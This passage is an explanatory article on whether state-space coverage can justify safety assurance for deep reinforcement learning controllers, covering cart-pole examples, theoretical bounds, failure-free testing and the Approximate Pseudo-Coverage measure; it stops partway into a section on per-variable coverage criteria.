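# State-space coverage as an assurance criterion for deep reinforcement learning controllers

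## What a learned controller is and what it means to cover its states

State-space coverage measures how many of the situations a controller could face have come up during its training or testing. A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands for the motors, often many times a second. Engineers have traditionally worked out the rule behind those commands by hand, from equations of motion. In deep reinforcement learning, a program learns the rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and stores it in a neural network, which is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (its weights).

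Nobody can tell from a trained network's weights what it will do in a given situation, so trust in a network that controls a drone or a car has to come from other evidence. Coverage is a natural candidate. Testers of conventional software and vehicles already measure what their tests have exercised, and a controller that learns from experience should do better in states it has experienced. It is much less clear whether that intuition can justify a safety decision.

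### Learning by trial and error

Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the introduction to a widely used library of simulated training tasks, describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The controller receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the machine and its surroundings at one moment, and picks an action. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The loop repeats until an end condition such as a fall or a time limit, and one such run is called an episode. The policy is the rule that turns each state into an action, and learning improves this rule.

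The loop is modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S (the state space), a set of actions A, a function p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. The angle of a falling pole is not enough to satisfy this assumption. A pole that leans 3° and is falling needs a different push from one that leans 3° and is swinging back up, so the state must also include the pole's angular velocity.

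The goal of training is to find a policy that maximises the expected return, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Many algorithms use an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm compares its old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and adjusts the weights to narrow the difference. It also tries some actions at random, because it cannot otherwise detect that an untried action is better. Engineers usually reduce this exploration as training goes on.

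The data therefore come from the policy's own behaviour, and a state that the policy never reaches contributes none. The network uses the same weights for all states, so adjusting them for one state changes the output in others. Because of this, the network can produce sensible actions in states it never visited, but it can also lose good actions it had already learned.

### Cart-pole

The standard teaching example is cart-pole, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright on top of it. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the state is four numbers: cart position, cart speed, pole angle and pole angular speed. The two actions push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1. An episode ends if the pole leans more than 12° from vertical, if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps, so the best possible score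 is 500.

The simulator starts each episode by drawing each of the four numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05. The angle is in radians, so the pole starts less than 3° from vertical. On a plot of cart position against pole angle, the starting region covers about 0.5% of the area in which an episode can continue. The data include states from the rest of that area only if the policy brings the system there.

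Training conventionally stops once the reward is high enough. For cart-pole, the usual rule is an average reward of at least 475 over 100 consecutive episodes, according to *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020), which proposes a way to measure coverage during training.

### What average reward leaves out

An episode's expected score is the sum, over all states, of n(s) × r(s), where n(s) is the expected number of visits to state s and r(s) is the reward for each visit. A state with n(s) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the score does not depend on what the policy would do there. In cart-pole every step scores 1, so 500 steps within a degree of vertical score the same as 500 steps of recovering from heavy leans. A policy can also meet the threshold of 475 averaged over 100 episodes if it drops the pole almost at once in five of them and balances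 it perfectly in the other 95.

Training data can cover a narrower range of states as the policy improves. In the cart-pole task, an early policy often drops the pole and fills the data with large angles, but a competent one keeps the pole near vertical, so large angles disappear from the data. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2018) suggests that training may then overwrite what the network had learned about strongly tilted states. If a later update causes one wrong push, the pole reaches an angle missing from recent data, the policy responds badly, and training on these unfamiliar states can destabilize it further. In the paper's experiment, ordinary networks that trained only on the latest step never maintained a consistently good cart-pole policy. The same kind of network did not have this problem in Catcher, a game of catching falling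 fruit, where even a good policy moves through much of the state space. This contrast is at most weak evidence for the explanation, because successive states in Catcher are also less alike, which separately makes learning easier.

de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, followed the forgetting more closely. Their task was to swing up and balance a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The algorithm trained on a store of the latest 50 episodes while exploration fell to a tenth of its initial strength. In the run they illustrate, the policy could swing the pendulum up in either direction after 100 episodes. By episode 390 it had lost the direction it was not using. By episode 507, after the preferred direction had flipped a few times, it could no longer balance the pendulum at all. Keeping every past experience,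 and replaying most often those with the largest errors in estimated return, largely avoided the problem. So a state can count as visited in training and still be one that the finished policy handles badly.

More varied experience is not always better. On a different task, positioning a steel ball with four electromagnets, de Bruin and colleagues found that more varied states in the data made performance significantly worse. They suspect that this task needs very accurate control in the states the policy actually visits, and that fitting other states makes that accuracy harder to achieve.

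The harm from narrow training also varies a lot between machines. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained simulated walking robots from nearly identical starting poses, then tested them from a wider range. A two-legged walker that scored 2,459 from its usual starts scored about 10 when each joint could start anywhere within its limits. Some of that drop occurred because the task was harder, but a policy trained on those wider starts scored 585. Narrow training did not hurt a simulated cheetah, which scored 2,118 from the widest starts, compared with 2,002 for the policy trained on them. Reda and colleagues attribute this to the body's natural stability, which brings it to much the same pose from many different starts.

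### Training, testing and service

Engineers can count visits by dividing the state space into regions called cells. Training coverage is how much of the state space the policy visited while learning, for instance the fraction of cells visited. Test coverage is the same quantity measured while testing the finished policy. The operational distribution is how often each state occurs once the policy is in service, and usually nobody knows it exactly in advance.

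These can differ widely even in cart-pole. Suppose that engineers ignore the speeds and split cart position into 8 bands of 0.6 units and pole angle into 12 bands of 2°, giving 96 cells. The visits below are invented, though the pattern is plausible. Early in training, the pole falls before the cart has gone far, so training covers every angle near the middle of the track. The cart reaches the outer track only later, once the policy balances well enough to drift that far, and by then the pole is nearly vertical. Tests of the finished policy begin from the standard starts, with the pole less than 3° from vertical. The policy corrects the lean quickly, so the cart stays on the inner half of the track and the pole stays within 4° of vertical. In service, the cart sits on a real bench, and people bump into it.

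| Region | Cells | Visited in training | Visited in testing | Share of steps in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner track, pole within 4° of vertical | 16 | Yes | Yes | 99.0% |
| Inner track with larger leans, or outer track with pole within 4° | 48 | Yes | No | 0.9% |
| Outer track, pole beyond 4° | 32 | No | No | 0.1% |

Training coverage is 64 cells out of 96, or 67%. Test coverage is 16 cells, or 17%, although the test score could easily be a perfect 500. The bottom row is a coverage gap in both training and testing, meaning a region that can occur in service but that neither one reached. It holds a third of the cells but accounts for only one step in a thousand of the service time, or an average of one step in every two full-length episodes. Despite that small share, the gap still matters if the policy drops the pole whenever it gets there. The 67% also overstates training coverage,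 because it counts a cell as visited regardless of how fast the pole was moving.

Testers could close part of this gap by widening the range of starting states, which Gymnasium has an option to do, so that some episodes begin with the pole already leaning heavily. Without a step like this, testing mostly revisits states the policy already reaches. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) sort states by how a policy could reach them. On-policy states are those the policy reaches from its usual starts. Off-policy states are those it does not reach but another policy could. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy could reach from those starts. A test in the training environment checks only on-policy states, and Witty, Lee and colleagues regard success there as the weakest form of generalisation.

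They also built a version of Amidar with an editable game state. In this Atari game, the player fills in line segments on a grid. In one example, they started a trained network from its normal position with one segment already filled. The training game could never produce that exact state, though if anything it is slightly closer to finishing the level. The network's reward fell by about a factor of ten. This case is only illustrative, but it shows a problem for coverage, because a list of states reachable in the training game would not have shown this one as missing.

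Something similar can happen when the track gets longer. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) trained 16 cart-pole networks on the usual track, which extends 2.4 units to either side, from near-static starts close to the centre. All 16 earned high rewards. On a longer track, only five still did, and the other 11 had low to mediocre average rewards. High training reward therefore could not have distinguished the five from the rest.

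Gaps are only one possible cause of such failures. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the study, lists a mismatch between training and operational data, rare cases that are underrepresented in the training data, and overfitting, where the network fits the peculiarities of its training data. Wider coverage addresses the mismatch and the rare cases fairly directly, but it is less obvious that it cures overfitting.

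### Assurance, and two claims about coverage

Assurance means building justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Its usual product is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Stating the use includes defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker declares the system fit to operate, such as road types, weather and speeds. For a cart-pole on a bench, the domain might be a level track of a certain length and bumps below a certain force. A coverage criterion is a rule for what training or testing must visit before it counts as sufficient, such as every cell in which the pole leans less than 10°.

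The distinction between training and testing also matters for organisational reasons. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing method for machine-learning safety cases. It calls for a training plan, an internal test plan for the developers, and a verification plan that an independent team writes and the developers do not see during development. It treats coverage of the operating domain as one property the data need, along with relevance, accuracy and balance.

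People who appeal to coverage may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that if training and testing have visited a large enough share of the state space, there are good grounds for believing that the controller will behave acceptably in service. The weak claim is that if a region can occur in service and training or testing never reached it, nobody should rely on the controller there without other evidence.

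The strong claim depends on three conditions. Visits during training must leave lasting competence behind, which the pendulum experiment puts in doubt. Good behaviour in one state must be informative about the rest of its cell. The state space that engineers counted must also include whatever conditions arise in service, such as a longer track. The weak claim requires much less, because it concerns what engineers may assume beforehand. The cheetah's narrow training turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't refute the weak claim, since engineers could not have known from the gap alone whether their controller was like the cheetah or the walker.

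## What theory says coverage can guarantee

To support the strong claim, engineers must infer something about the controller's behavior in service from the states visited during training or testing. Several theorems allow this inference, each under its own assumptions.

### Splitting the risk

Call the set of visited states the covered region. An episode that fails either leaves this region at some point or stays inside it and fails there, so

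P(failure) ≤ P(leaving the covered region) + P(failing without leaving it).

Coverage is relevant only to the first term. The second depends on how well the policy acts in familiar states, which a count of visited cells does not measure.

In the cart-pole example, an episode spends an average of half a step in the gap left by both training and testing. If those steps come in bursts of 25, about one episode in 50 enters the gap, and the first term is 2%. If the policy also fails in 0.1% of the episodes that stay out of the gap, the bound is about 2.1%. Closing the gap would remove the 2%, but the new total would depend on how well the policy had learned to act in the former gap.

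The bound is pessimistic because it treats every departure as a failure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives the exact version for a classifier, where overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in well-supported and poorly supported states, weighted by how often those states occur. By the same arithmetic, if the policy recovers from half of its visits to the gap, about 1.1% of episodes fail. But nobody can justify assuming one half without evidence from inside the gap, so a cautious engineer has to use the 2.1% bound.

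### When service visits a state more often than training did

A state can be in the covered region and still be much rarer in training than in service. Let μ(s) be the share of training steps spent in state s, ν(s) the share of service steps, and err(s) the chance that the finished policy acts wrongly there. Suppose service visits no state more than C times as often as training did, so that ν(s) ≤ C·μ(s) everywhere. Multiplying by err(s) and adding up over all states gives

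Σ ν(s)·err(s) ≤ C · Σ μ(s)·err(s).

The average error in service is therefore at most C times the average error over the training states. Learning theorists call the smallest such C the concentrability coefficient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses the inequality to transfer error estimates from one distribution of states to another.

For example, if the finished policy errs on one step in 100,000 across the training states and C is 5, it errs on at most five steps in 100,000 in service, or at most 0.025 errors per 500-step episode. Engineers would have to measure the first rate by testing the final network on a sample of training states, because training logs record the mistakes of earlier versions and the pendulum experiment showed that a policy can lose skills it once had.

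C depends on how often each state is visited, which a map of visited cells doesn't record. If heavy leans made up one training step in a million but make up one service step in a thousand, C is at least 1,000, even though the map marks those cells as visited. A single state that occurs in service but never occurred in training makes C infinite, however rare it is. One way around this is to use the risk split, applying the inequality only inside the covered region and counting every step outside it as an error.

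### What coverage does for learning

Theorists mostly use C to ask how much data an algorithm needs to find a good policy. The clearest results are for offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed log of past steps and cannot try new actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues for the case in which C compares the log with the states and actions of the best policy. If C is finite, an algorithm can come within ε of the best possible return with a number of samples proportional to S·H²·C/ε², where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode. If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a policy better than the one that produced the log.

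The second half of that result supports the weak claim about coverage. The first half is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of samples scales with 1/ε². If each episode returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, guaranteeing a failure rate within one in a million of the best achievable requires ε = 10⁻⁶, so the number of samples includes a factor of 10¹².

The formula also contains S, which is enormous for a robot. To avoid depending on S, an algorithm has to generalise from visited states to others, usually by choosing its estimate of Q(s, a) from a limited family of functions, such as those a given network can represent. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that good coverage and a family containing the right answer are not enough to remove this dependence. They constructed problems with two actions, a C of at most 16 and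 a family of only two candidate functions, which contained the correct Q for every policy. Any algorithm still needed a number of samples that grew at least as fast as the cube root of S, so a thousand times as many states meant at least ten times as much data.

Their construction is hard because the log includes states that no policy can reach, which they call over-coverage. These states create misleading correlations with the reachable ones, so the algorithm cannot work out where its actions lead. A second theorem shows that logging only states that some policy does reach would not solve the problem, because the data requirement then grows either with S or exponentially with C or with the effective length of an episode.

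Che's *A Tutorial* (2025) tabulates which combinations of conditions are enough when Q is a weighted sum of known features. Che credits Tkachuk and colleagues (2024) with showing that good coverage of all policies is enough if the log consists of complete episodes instead of isolated steps. Jia and colleagues (2024) showed that complete episodes do not help if coverage and a correct representation hold for only one policy.

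Isolated steps also suffice under a stronger condition called Bellman completeness. It requires that when the algorithm updates any function in its family, the ideal result is also in the family. Jiang and Xie point out that a larger family can violate this condition more badly than a smaller one, so engineers cannot guarantee it by using a bigger network. They also cite a 1996 counterexample by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which a standard algorithm diverges despite infinite data, exact optimisation and a family that contains the true answer.

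Most controllers for robots learn online, in a simulator where the algorithm can try things out, which is an easier setting. Foster and colleagues note that their first barrier disappears if the algorithm can restart the simulator from the logged states. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) studied the case where a distribution that covers the states well exists but the algorithm doesn't know it. They define the coverability of a task as the smallest C that any distribution could achieve against all the policies under consideration. Given completeness, an algorithm called GOLF has an average shortfall per episode from the best return that shrinks roughly in proportion to H·√(coverability/T) after T episodes, so running four times as many episodes roughly halves the shortfall.

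Coverability can be small even when the state space is vast. If a game shows millions of screens but has only a few hundred underlying situations, coverability grows with the number of situations, not screens. The same would be true of a drone whose camera images all derive from a few variables. But unlike ordinary deep reinforcement learning, GOLF explores deliberately, by always running the policy with the most optimistic estimate still consistent with its data. Xie and colleagues also proved that weaker conditions fail in online learning. In particular, a distribution that covers only the best policy does not guarantee that the policy can be found efficiently.

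None of these theorems certifies a particular network. They bound average return, which can hide rare failures, and they assume properties of the function family that nobody knows how to check for a large network. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the usual definition of C involves the unknown best policy, so practitioners can only compute stand-ins for it. A safety engineer with a finished policy has a slightly easier task because that policy is known, but still has to find out how often each state occurs in service.

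Jiang and Xie describe one way in which the density-ratio condition is stricter than necessary. If the errors are known to be a weighted sum of a few features, the data only need to vary in every feature direction that occurs in service, and the guarantee can hold even where C is infinite. In the simplest case, a straight line, two well-separated points determine the line everywhere, including in unvisited cells. The coverage needed therefore depends on how much structure can be assumed, which for a deep network is usually very little.

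### The grid argument

A different argument covers every state, including those between the tested ones. Let m(s) be the safety margin when the policy starts from state s. For cart-pole, this could be 12° minus the largest lean in the rest of the episode. Suppose that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance between starting states. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity, with L as the Lipschitz constant. Suppose also that every state s has a tested point x within distance h. Then

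m(s) ≥ m(x) − L·h.

If every tested point has a margin of at least L·h, no state has a negative margin, and all of them are safe.

When only the starting lean varies and the other three numbers are fixed at zero, tests at −2°, 0° and 2° come within 1° of every starting lean from −3° to 3°, so h is 1°. If changing the starting lean by 1° changes the largest later lean by at most 3°, L is 3. Then, if the pole never leans more than 9° in the three tests, it never leans more than 12° from any start between −3° and 3°.

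This is a much stronger conclusion than random sampling can give. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) also states that finitely many samples can rule out every violation only with such an assumption. The method also works on learned policies. In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm produces an initial network policy, and a verifier then checks a stability condition only at the centres of grid cells. The checked condition is slightly stricter than the required one, to account for the points between the centres. Formal verifiers can also replace point tests with calculations over whole regions.

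The main obstacle is the number of points. With ten points per axis, cart-pole's four state variables require 10⁴ points, which a simulator can test quickly. A traffic scene with five vehicles, each described by four continuous features, has 20 axes and requires 10²⁰ points, which would take about three million years at a million tests per second. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 16 for cart-pole and by about a million for the traffic scene. Even at the same spacing, the corners of a cell lie further from its centre in higher dimensions. If each axis has length 1, the worst distance h is 0.10 with four axes and 0.22 with 20, so the margin required in the tests is also more than twice as large for the same L.

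Random visits are less efficient than a grid because they need more samples to reach every cell. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a paper on checking simulators written as program code, shows that if M samples fall uniformly over K cells of equal size, the chance that some cell remains empty is at most K(1 − 1/K)^M. For cart-pole's 10,000 cells, it takes about 138,000 random starts to bring this bound down to 1%. A policy's own visits are far from uniform, so it would need even more of them.

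Longer episodes can require a finer grid, because small differences at the start can grow. If nearby trajectories separate at a rate of up to λ per second, the gap between two starts can widen by a factor of e^(λT) after T seconds. With λ equal to 1, the factor is 148 after five seconds, and compensating for it on all four cart-pole axes would take about 480 million times as many grid points. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes a lower bound of this kind for methods that simulate trajectories and check where they end. In the worst case, the number of samples must grow exponentially with both the dimension and the time horizon, however the samples are chosen. Many controllers avoid the worst case because a policy that balances well brings nearby trajectories together, but engineers would have to establish that property before they could rely on it.

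The grid argument also requires an upper bound on L. Estimating L from samples, for instance by taking the steepest change between neighbouring tests, can miss a steeper change between two other points. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) warns that such estimates are generally not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

### Where smoothness fails

For some machines, no finite L exists. A walking robot that just clears a step would trip if its foot were a millimetre lower, and moving the two starting states closer together does not bring the outcomes closer. In *ContactNets*, Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020) identify impacts and stiction as sources of such jumps. Impacts change velocities almost instantly, and stiction is the friction that holds a resting object in place until the force on it passes a threshold. They found that common methods of learning a robot's dynamics make unrealistic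 predictions because they assume continuous motion.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* gives a coverage certificate that applies only to pairs of models that vary smoothly. The certificate does not cover a wall, because the motion changes abruptly there. If a simulator lacks the wall, even a dense net of samples will not reveal the omission when it misses the contact.

Engineers can sometimes choose a smoother margin. The distance between two cars changes continuously until they touch, whereas a yes-or-no collision signal jumps. *Agile But Safe* (2024), a study of a fast four-legged robot, relied on theory that requires a Lipschitz failure signal, so it replaced the jump with values that rise in steps from −0.8 to 1 over the last ten time steps before a collision. Without this change, the learned estimate failed to flag collisions at the sides of obstacles. The change made learning easier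 but did not make the physical impact less abrupt. A smoother margin also suits a car, which should never touch anything, better than a walking robot, which makes and breaks contact at every step.

Cart-pole slightly violates the assumption because its policy can only push left or right, so two almost identical states on either side of the switching point receive opposite pushes. The 10⁴ points are enough only if the policy's later corrections keep the effect of this abrupt change within the margin.

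### Estimating how much is still unseen

When a grid is too large to cover, testers can still estimate how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on the Enigma cipher, and ecologists use it to estimate what proportion of the animals in a forest belong to unrecorded species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing. If n samples have produced f₁ species seen exactly once, the chance that the next sample belongs to a new species is about f₁/n.

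An episode passes through many cells, like a trap that catches several species at once. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) showed that the same formula then estimates the expected number of new species in the next catch. If 50 cells were each visited in exactly one of 10,000 test episodes, the next episode should visit about 50/10,000 = 0.005 new cells on average.

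This is because each episode adds to the other 9,999 only the cells that it alone visited. There are 50 such cells in total, so an episode adds 50/10,000 new cells on average. An episode that enters new territory adds at least one cell, so the estimated chance of entering new territory is at most 0.5%. The chance is lower if new cells come in clusters. For example, if the 50 cells came from ten episodes with five each, it is about one in a thousand.

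A coverage percentage does not show how quickly testing is still finding new cells. Suppose two test campaigns of 10,000 episodes each visit 6,000 of 10,000 cells, so both have 60% coverage. In the first, 50 cells were visited in only one episode; in the second, 4,000 were. The second should find 0.4 new cells per additional episode, 80 times as many as the first. The 4,000 cells missing from the first campaign may be mostly physically unreachable, whereas the second campaign clearly stopped too early. The percentage also depends on how many cells the engineers divided the state space into, while the estimate of new cells per episode does not require that total.

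The estimate is valid only for the process that generated the samples. To estimate coverage in service, engineers have to draw episodes independently from the operational distribution. In the cart-pole example, tests from the standard starts keep revisiting the same 16 cells. After 10,000 of these tests, the estimate would be close to zero, which would be correct for the next test from a standard start. In service, however, one step in a hundred falls outside those cells. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzing, a form of automated testing that generates and mutates many inputs to find failures. Fuzzing results hold only within the range of inputs the tool can produce, and most fuzzing tools never vary the operating system, the date or anything else around the program.

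The sampling process must also stay the same throughout. Training changes the policy and therefore the states it visits, so the formula applies to tests of a frozen policy. Forecasts can also go wrong when a fuzzer adapts to its own discoveries, as Böhme saw. Ten minutes into testing an image-processing program, a related formula predicted that coverage of program statements would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. The forecasts from later starting points were mostly within a percentage point.

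Pal and colleagues define a stricter measure, the probability of being in a state with fewer than a chosen number of samples. They report that states with fewer than five samples hold about 95% of the probability, both in recordings from wearable sensors and in a set of 275 hospital admissions. Those figures depend on how finely they divided the state space into cells. The calculation also used raw sample frequencies, which assign zero probability to unseen states, so it omits the probability that the Good-Turing method was designed to estimate.

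### What failure-free testing adds

Böhme turns the estimate into a bound on failures by classifying test inputs by both the behaviour they trigger and whether they fail. If no test has failed, every failing type is still undiscovered, so the chance that the next input fails is at most the chance that it belongs to a new type. In the example above, this would put the failure rate at no more than about 0.5%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) repeats the argument.

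Counting failures instead of cells gives a tighter bound here. A policy that fails with probability p per episode gets through n independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p were 0.03%, the policy would get through 10,000 episodes only about 5% of the time. Ten thousand failure-free episodes therefore support a failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, which is one-seventeenth of the bound from counting cells. The new bound also covers failures that start in a small part of a visited cell. The cell count can miss these, because f₁/n is zero whenever every visited cell came up in at least two episodes.

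*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) states that confidence in a failure rate below ε requires at least 1/ε episodes of ordinary random testing. After 1/ε episodes, a policy with failure rate ε still has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and reducing this to 5% takes about 3/ε episodes. The paper gives the example of a car company for which one at-fault crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test for at least 100 million miles, or about 300 million for 95% confidence, and start again after any change that could affect safety. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so 10,000 random tests would have missed the problem 91% of the time. A directed search found falls far sooner.

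The rule does not depend on cells, smoothness or the number of dimensions, so it requires the same number of tests for cart-pole as for five vehicles in traffic. It can also be extended to tests that do not match service exactly. If testing and service differ only in how often each starting condition occurs, and no condition is more than C times as common in service as in testing (a density ratio of at most C), the failure rate in service is at most C times the rate in testing. So where engineers can sample from the operational distribution and recognise failures, counting failures gives a better bound than counting cells.

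Coverage is more useful where those conditions don't hold. A log of human driving contains no failures by a controller that hasn't been installed yet, but it shows how often new road conditions appear. Coverage also shows which states have no recorded failures only because they were never tested, which a single failure rate cannot show.

### Hidden variables and sequences

Every count of cells depends on which variables engineers include in the state. Suppose the cart-pole track can have any of ten levels of friction and training used only one. Adding friction to the state turns 96 cells into 960, so the same 64 visited cells give 6.7% coverage instead of 67%. Pal and colleagues state the general rule that merging states can only increase the number of samples in each, so a coarse description understates how much of service lacks support. They also note that each added variable multiplies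 the number of combinations by the number of values it can take, so engineers cannot add every variable they think of.

The Good-Turing estimate has the same weakness, since a new level of friction does not count as a new cell. Failure-free testing is less vulnerable because, if friction varies during the tests as it does in service, the failure rate reflects its effect even if nobody measures it. Ten thousand tests on one dry track would not show how the controller performs at other levels of friction.

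If the Markov assumption holds and the policy has no memory, the sequence of states leading to the current one does not affect what happens next. It can matter when the state omits a relevant variable, such as the temperature of a motor that weakens as it heats up. Tests may have covered every individual correction many times, but 20 hard corrections in a row would make the motor hotter than it was in any test. A coverage map of position, speed and angle would not show this gap.

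Jiang and Xie explain how much a complete state reduces the data needed for coverage. In a task with one state and two actions, a policy that picks actions at random takes each action in about half of the steps, so a modest log covers both. A method that ignores the state and compares whole sequences of actions needs the exact sequence to appear in the log. For 20 steps, a random policy produces a given sequence about once in a million episodes. For a 500-step cart-pole episode, the number of possible sequences exceeds 10¹⁵⁰. Covering them all is infeasible, so engineers have to add the variable that carries the history, such as motor temperature, to the state or show that it has no effect on safety.

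## How coverage of visited states is measured

Theorems about coverage assume that the covered region is already known. For a real controller, engineers have to identify it from a log of visited states. Each state is a list of decimal numbers, so hardly any two are exactly alike. A measure of coverage therefore needs either a rule for when two states are close enough to count as the same or some way to use the distances between them. It also needs a definition of full coverage. Depending on these choices, the same log can score 100% on one reasonable measure and 10% on another.

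### Approximate Pseudo-Coverage

Kusari made the first proposal of this kind for deep reinforcement learning in December 2020. Kusari's complaint was that existing algorithms rely on randomness in the simulator and assume that it covers the whole state space. With many state variables that assumption may leave gaps, which could prove fatal in the real world, and Kusari knew of no published way to look for them. The proposed measure, Approximate Pseudo-Coverage (APC), takes four steps:

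1. Run k training episodes and store every visited state in a buffer.
2. Project the stored states onto a two-dimensional map, using a method called t-SNE.
3. Lay a grid over the map.
4. Divide the number of cells that contain at least one state by the total number of cells.

If the grid has 400 cells and 240 of them contain a state, APC is 60%. The projection keeps the number of cells manageable because the map has only two axes, however many variables the state has. A grid over the original variables of a traffic scene can need 10²⁰ cells.

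t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is a standard way to draw data with many variables on a flat page. For each pair of states i and j, it computes a neighbour probability p(j | i) proportional to exp(−d²/2σᵢ²), where d is the distance between the two states. The width σᵢ differs from state to state. The method chooses it so that every state has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, often about 30. It then places one point on the map for each state, defines closeness on the map by 1/(1 + distance²), and moves the points until closeness on the map matches the neighbour probabilities as well as possible. States that were near neighbours usually end up side by side.

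Kusari also proposed raising coverage by choosing the states from which training episodes start. The method uses a rapidly-exploring random tree, a technique from robot motion planning. The tree begins as a single state. In each round, the program picks a random point in the state space, finds the nearest state in the tree, and adds a new state a short step from that state towards the random point. Most random points fall in large empty regions, so the tree grows into those regions quickly. Episodes that start from the tree's states can collect data from states that the policy would rarely reach by itself, if the simulator allows any starting state.

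In *Randomized Simulation of Hybrid Systems For Circuit Validation*, Dang and Nahhal had already adapted random trees to test electronic circuits, because a basic random tree guarantees good coverage. They also studied the conditions under which a modified tree keeps that guarantee.

In 50 cart-pole runs, Kusari found that the tree starts raised APC by 19.5% and reward by 42.3% at 1,000 episodes. Kusari also tried the method on simulated highway driving but reported only one run, which is very little evidence given how much training results vary with the random seed.

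The cart-pole gains in reward and APC are linked because each step earns a reward of 1 and adds one state to the buffer. A policy that scores 42.3% more therefore supplies 42.3% more states from the same number of episodes. More states tend to occupy more cells even if they all come from the same region, so some of the rise in APC may reflect longer episodes instead of wider exploration.

Kusari did not measure a failure rate. Average reward is a partial substitute in cart-pole, since an episode scores below 500 only if the pole falls or the cart moves too far. But average reward doesn't show whether the policies trained from tree starts recover better from unusual states, and an assurance argument would need that evidence.

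### What the projection does to the score

t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but not areas. Take a cart-pole log in which the pole leans up to 10° either way, and make a second log by dividing every number in the first by ten, so that the pole never leans more than 1°. All distances shrink tenfold. t-SNE responds by choosing widths σᵢ that are ten times smaller, so every neighbour probability stays the same. Apart from randomness in how the points settle, the two maps are identical and so are their APC scores. Yet the second log spans only a ten-thousandth of the first one's volume in the four state variables.

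Within a single t-SNE map, the area that a group of states takes up also depends more on how many states there are than on how much of the state space they span. If 9,000 of 10,000 states lie within a degree of vertical, t-SNE tends to spread them over most of the map and squeeze the 1,000 states that lean further into the rest.

Another problem is that Kusari fits a new projection to each buffer. Cells in the map of episodes 1–100 therefore don't correspond to cells in the map of episodes 901–1,000, so engineers cannot combine the two maps or check whether the later episodes visited states that the earlier ones missed. A rise in APC between the two could come from new states or from a different layout of old ones.

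For assurance, though, the most serious weakness is the total against which coverage is measured. The grid's bounds come from the states in the buffer, so the grid may leave out regions that training never visited. A cart-pole policy that never leaves the inner half of the track could score very well, because the outer half would not count as missing.

The score can also fall when coverage improves, because the grid's extent changes with the data. Suppose, ignoring the distortions of t-SNE, that a log fills all 25 cells of a 5 by 5 grid and scores 100%. One more episode then reaches a distant state, and the grid has to stretch to 10 by 10 cells of the same size to include it. The log now fills 26 cells instead of 25, but its score drops to 26% because the grid has 100 cells.

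Engineers could avoid some of this by fitting one projection to a reference set of states and using it for every log. Ordinary t-SNE isn't suited to that because it positions only the points it was given and produces no formula for placing new ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the few directions in which they vary most, does provide one. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses PCA to judge the variety of crashes that automated tests find. It clusters the projected test inputs and the projected trajectories separately, then counts how many clusters contain a crash. This count measures the failures found and excludes regions where the tests ran without a crash.

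*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), describes another two-dimensional map, which Neelofar and colleagues designed for testing self-driving systems. Their method identifies the features of a driving scenario that most affect safety, then projects scenarios onto a plane and measures what share of the total scenario region the tests span. This is a better basis for assurance than APC in that it selects features for their relevance to safety and uses a total that does not shrink to fit the tests. It still depends on how well the total scenario region is defined.

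### Dividing up the variables themselves

The more direct approach is to split each state variable into sections and skip the projection. Guo and colleagues describe criteria of this type that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024 for testing deep reinforcement learning. The criteria use the range of each variable seen in training:

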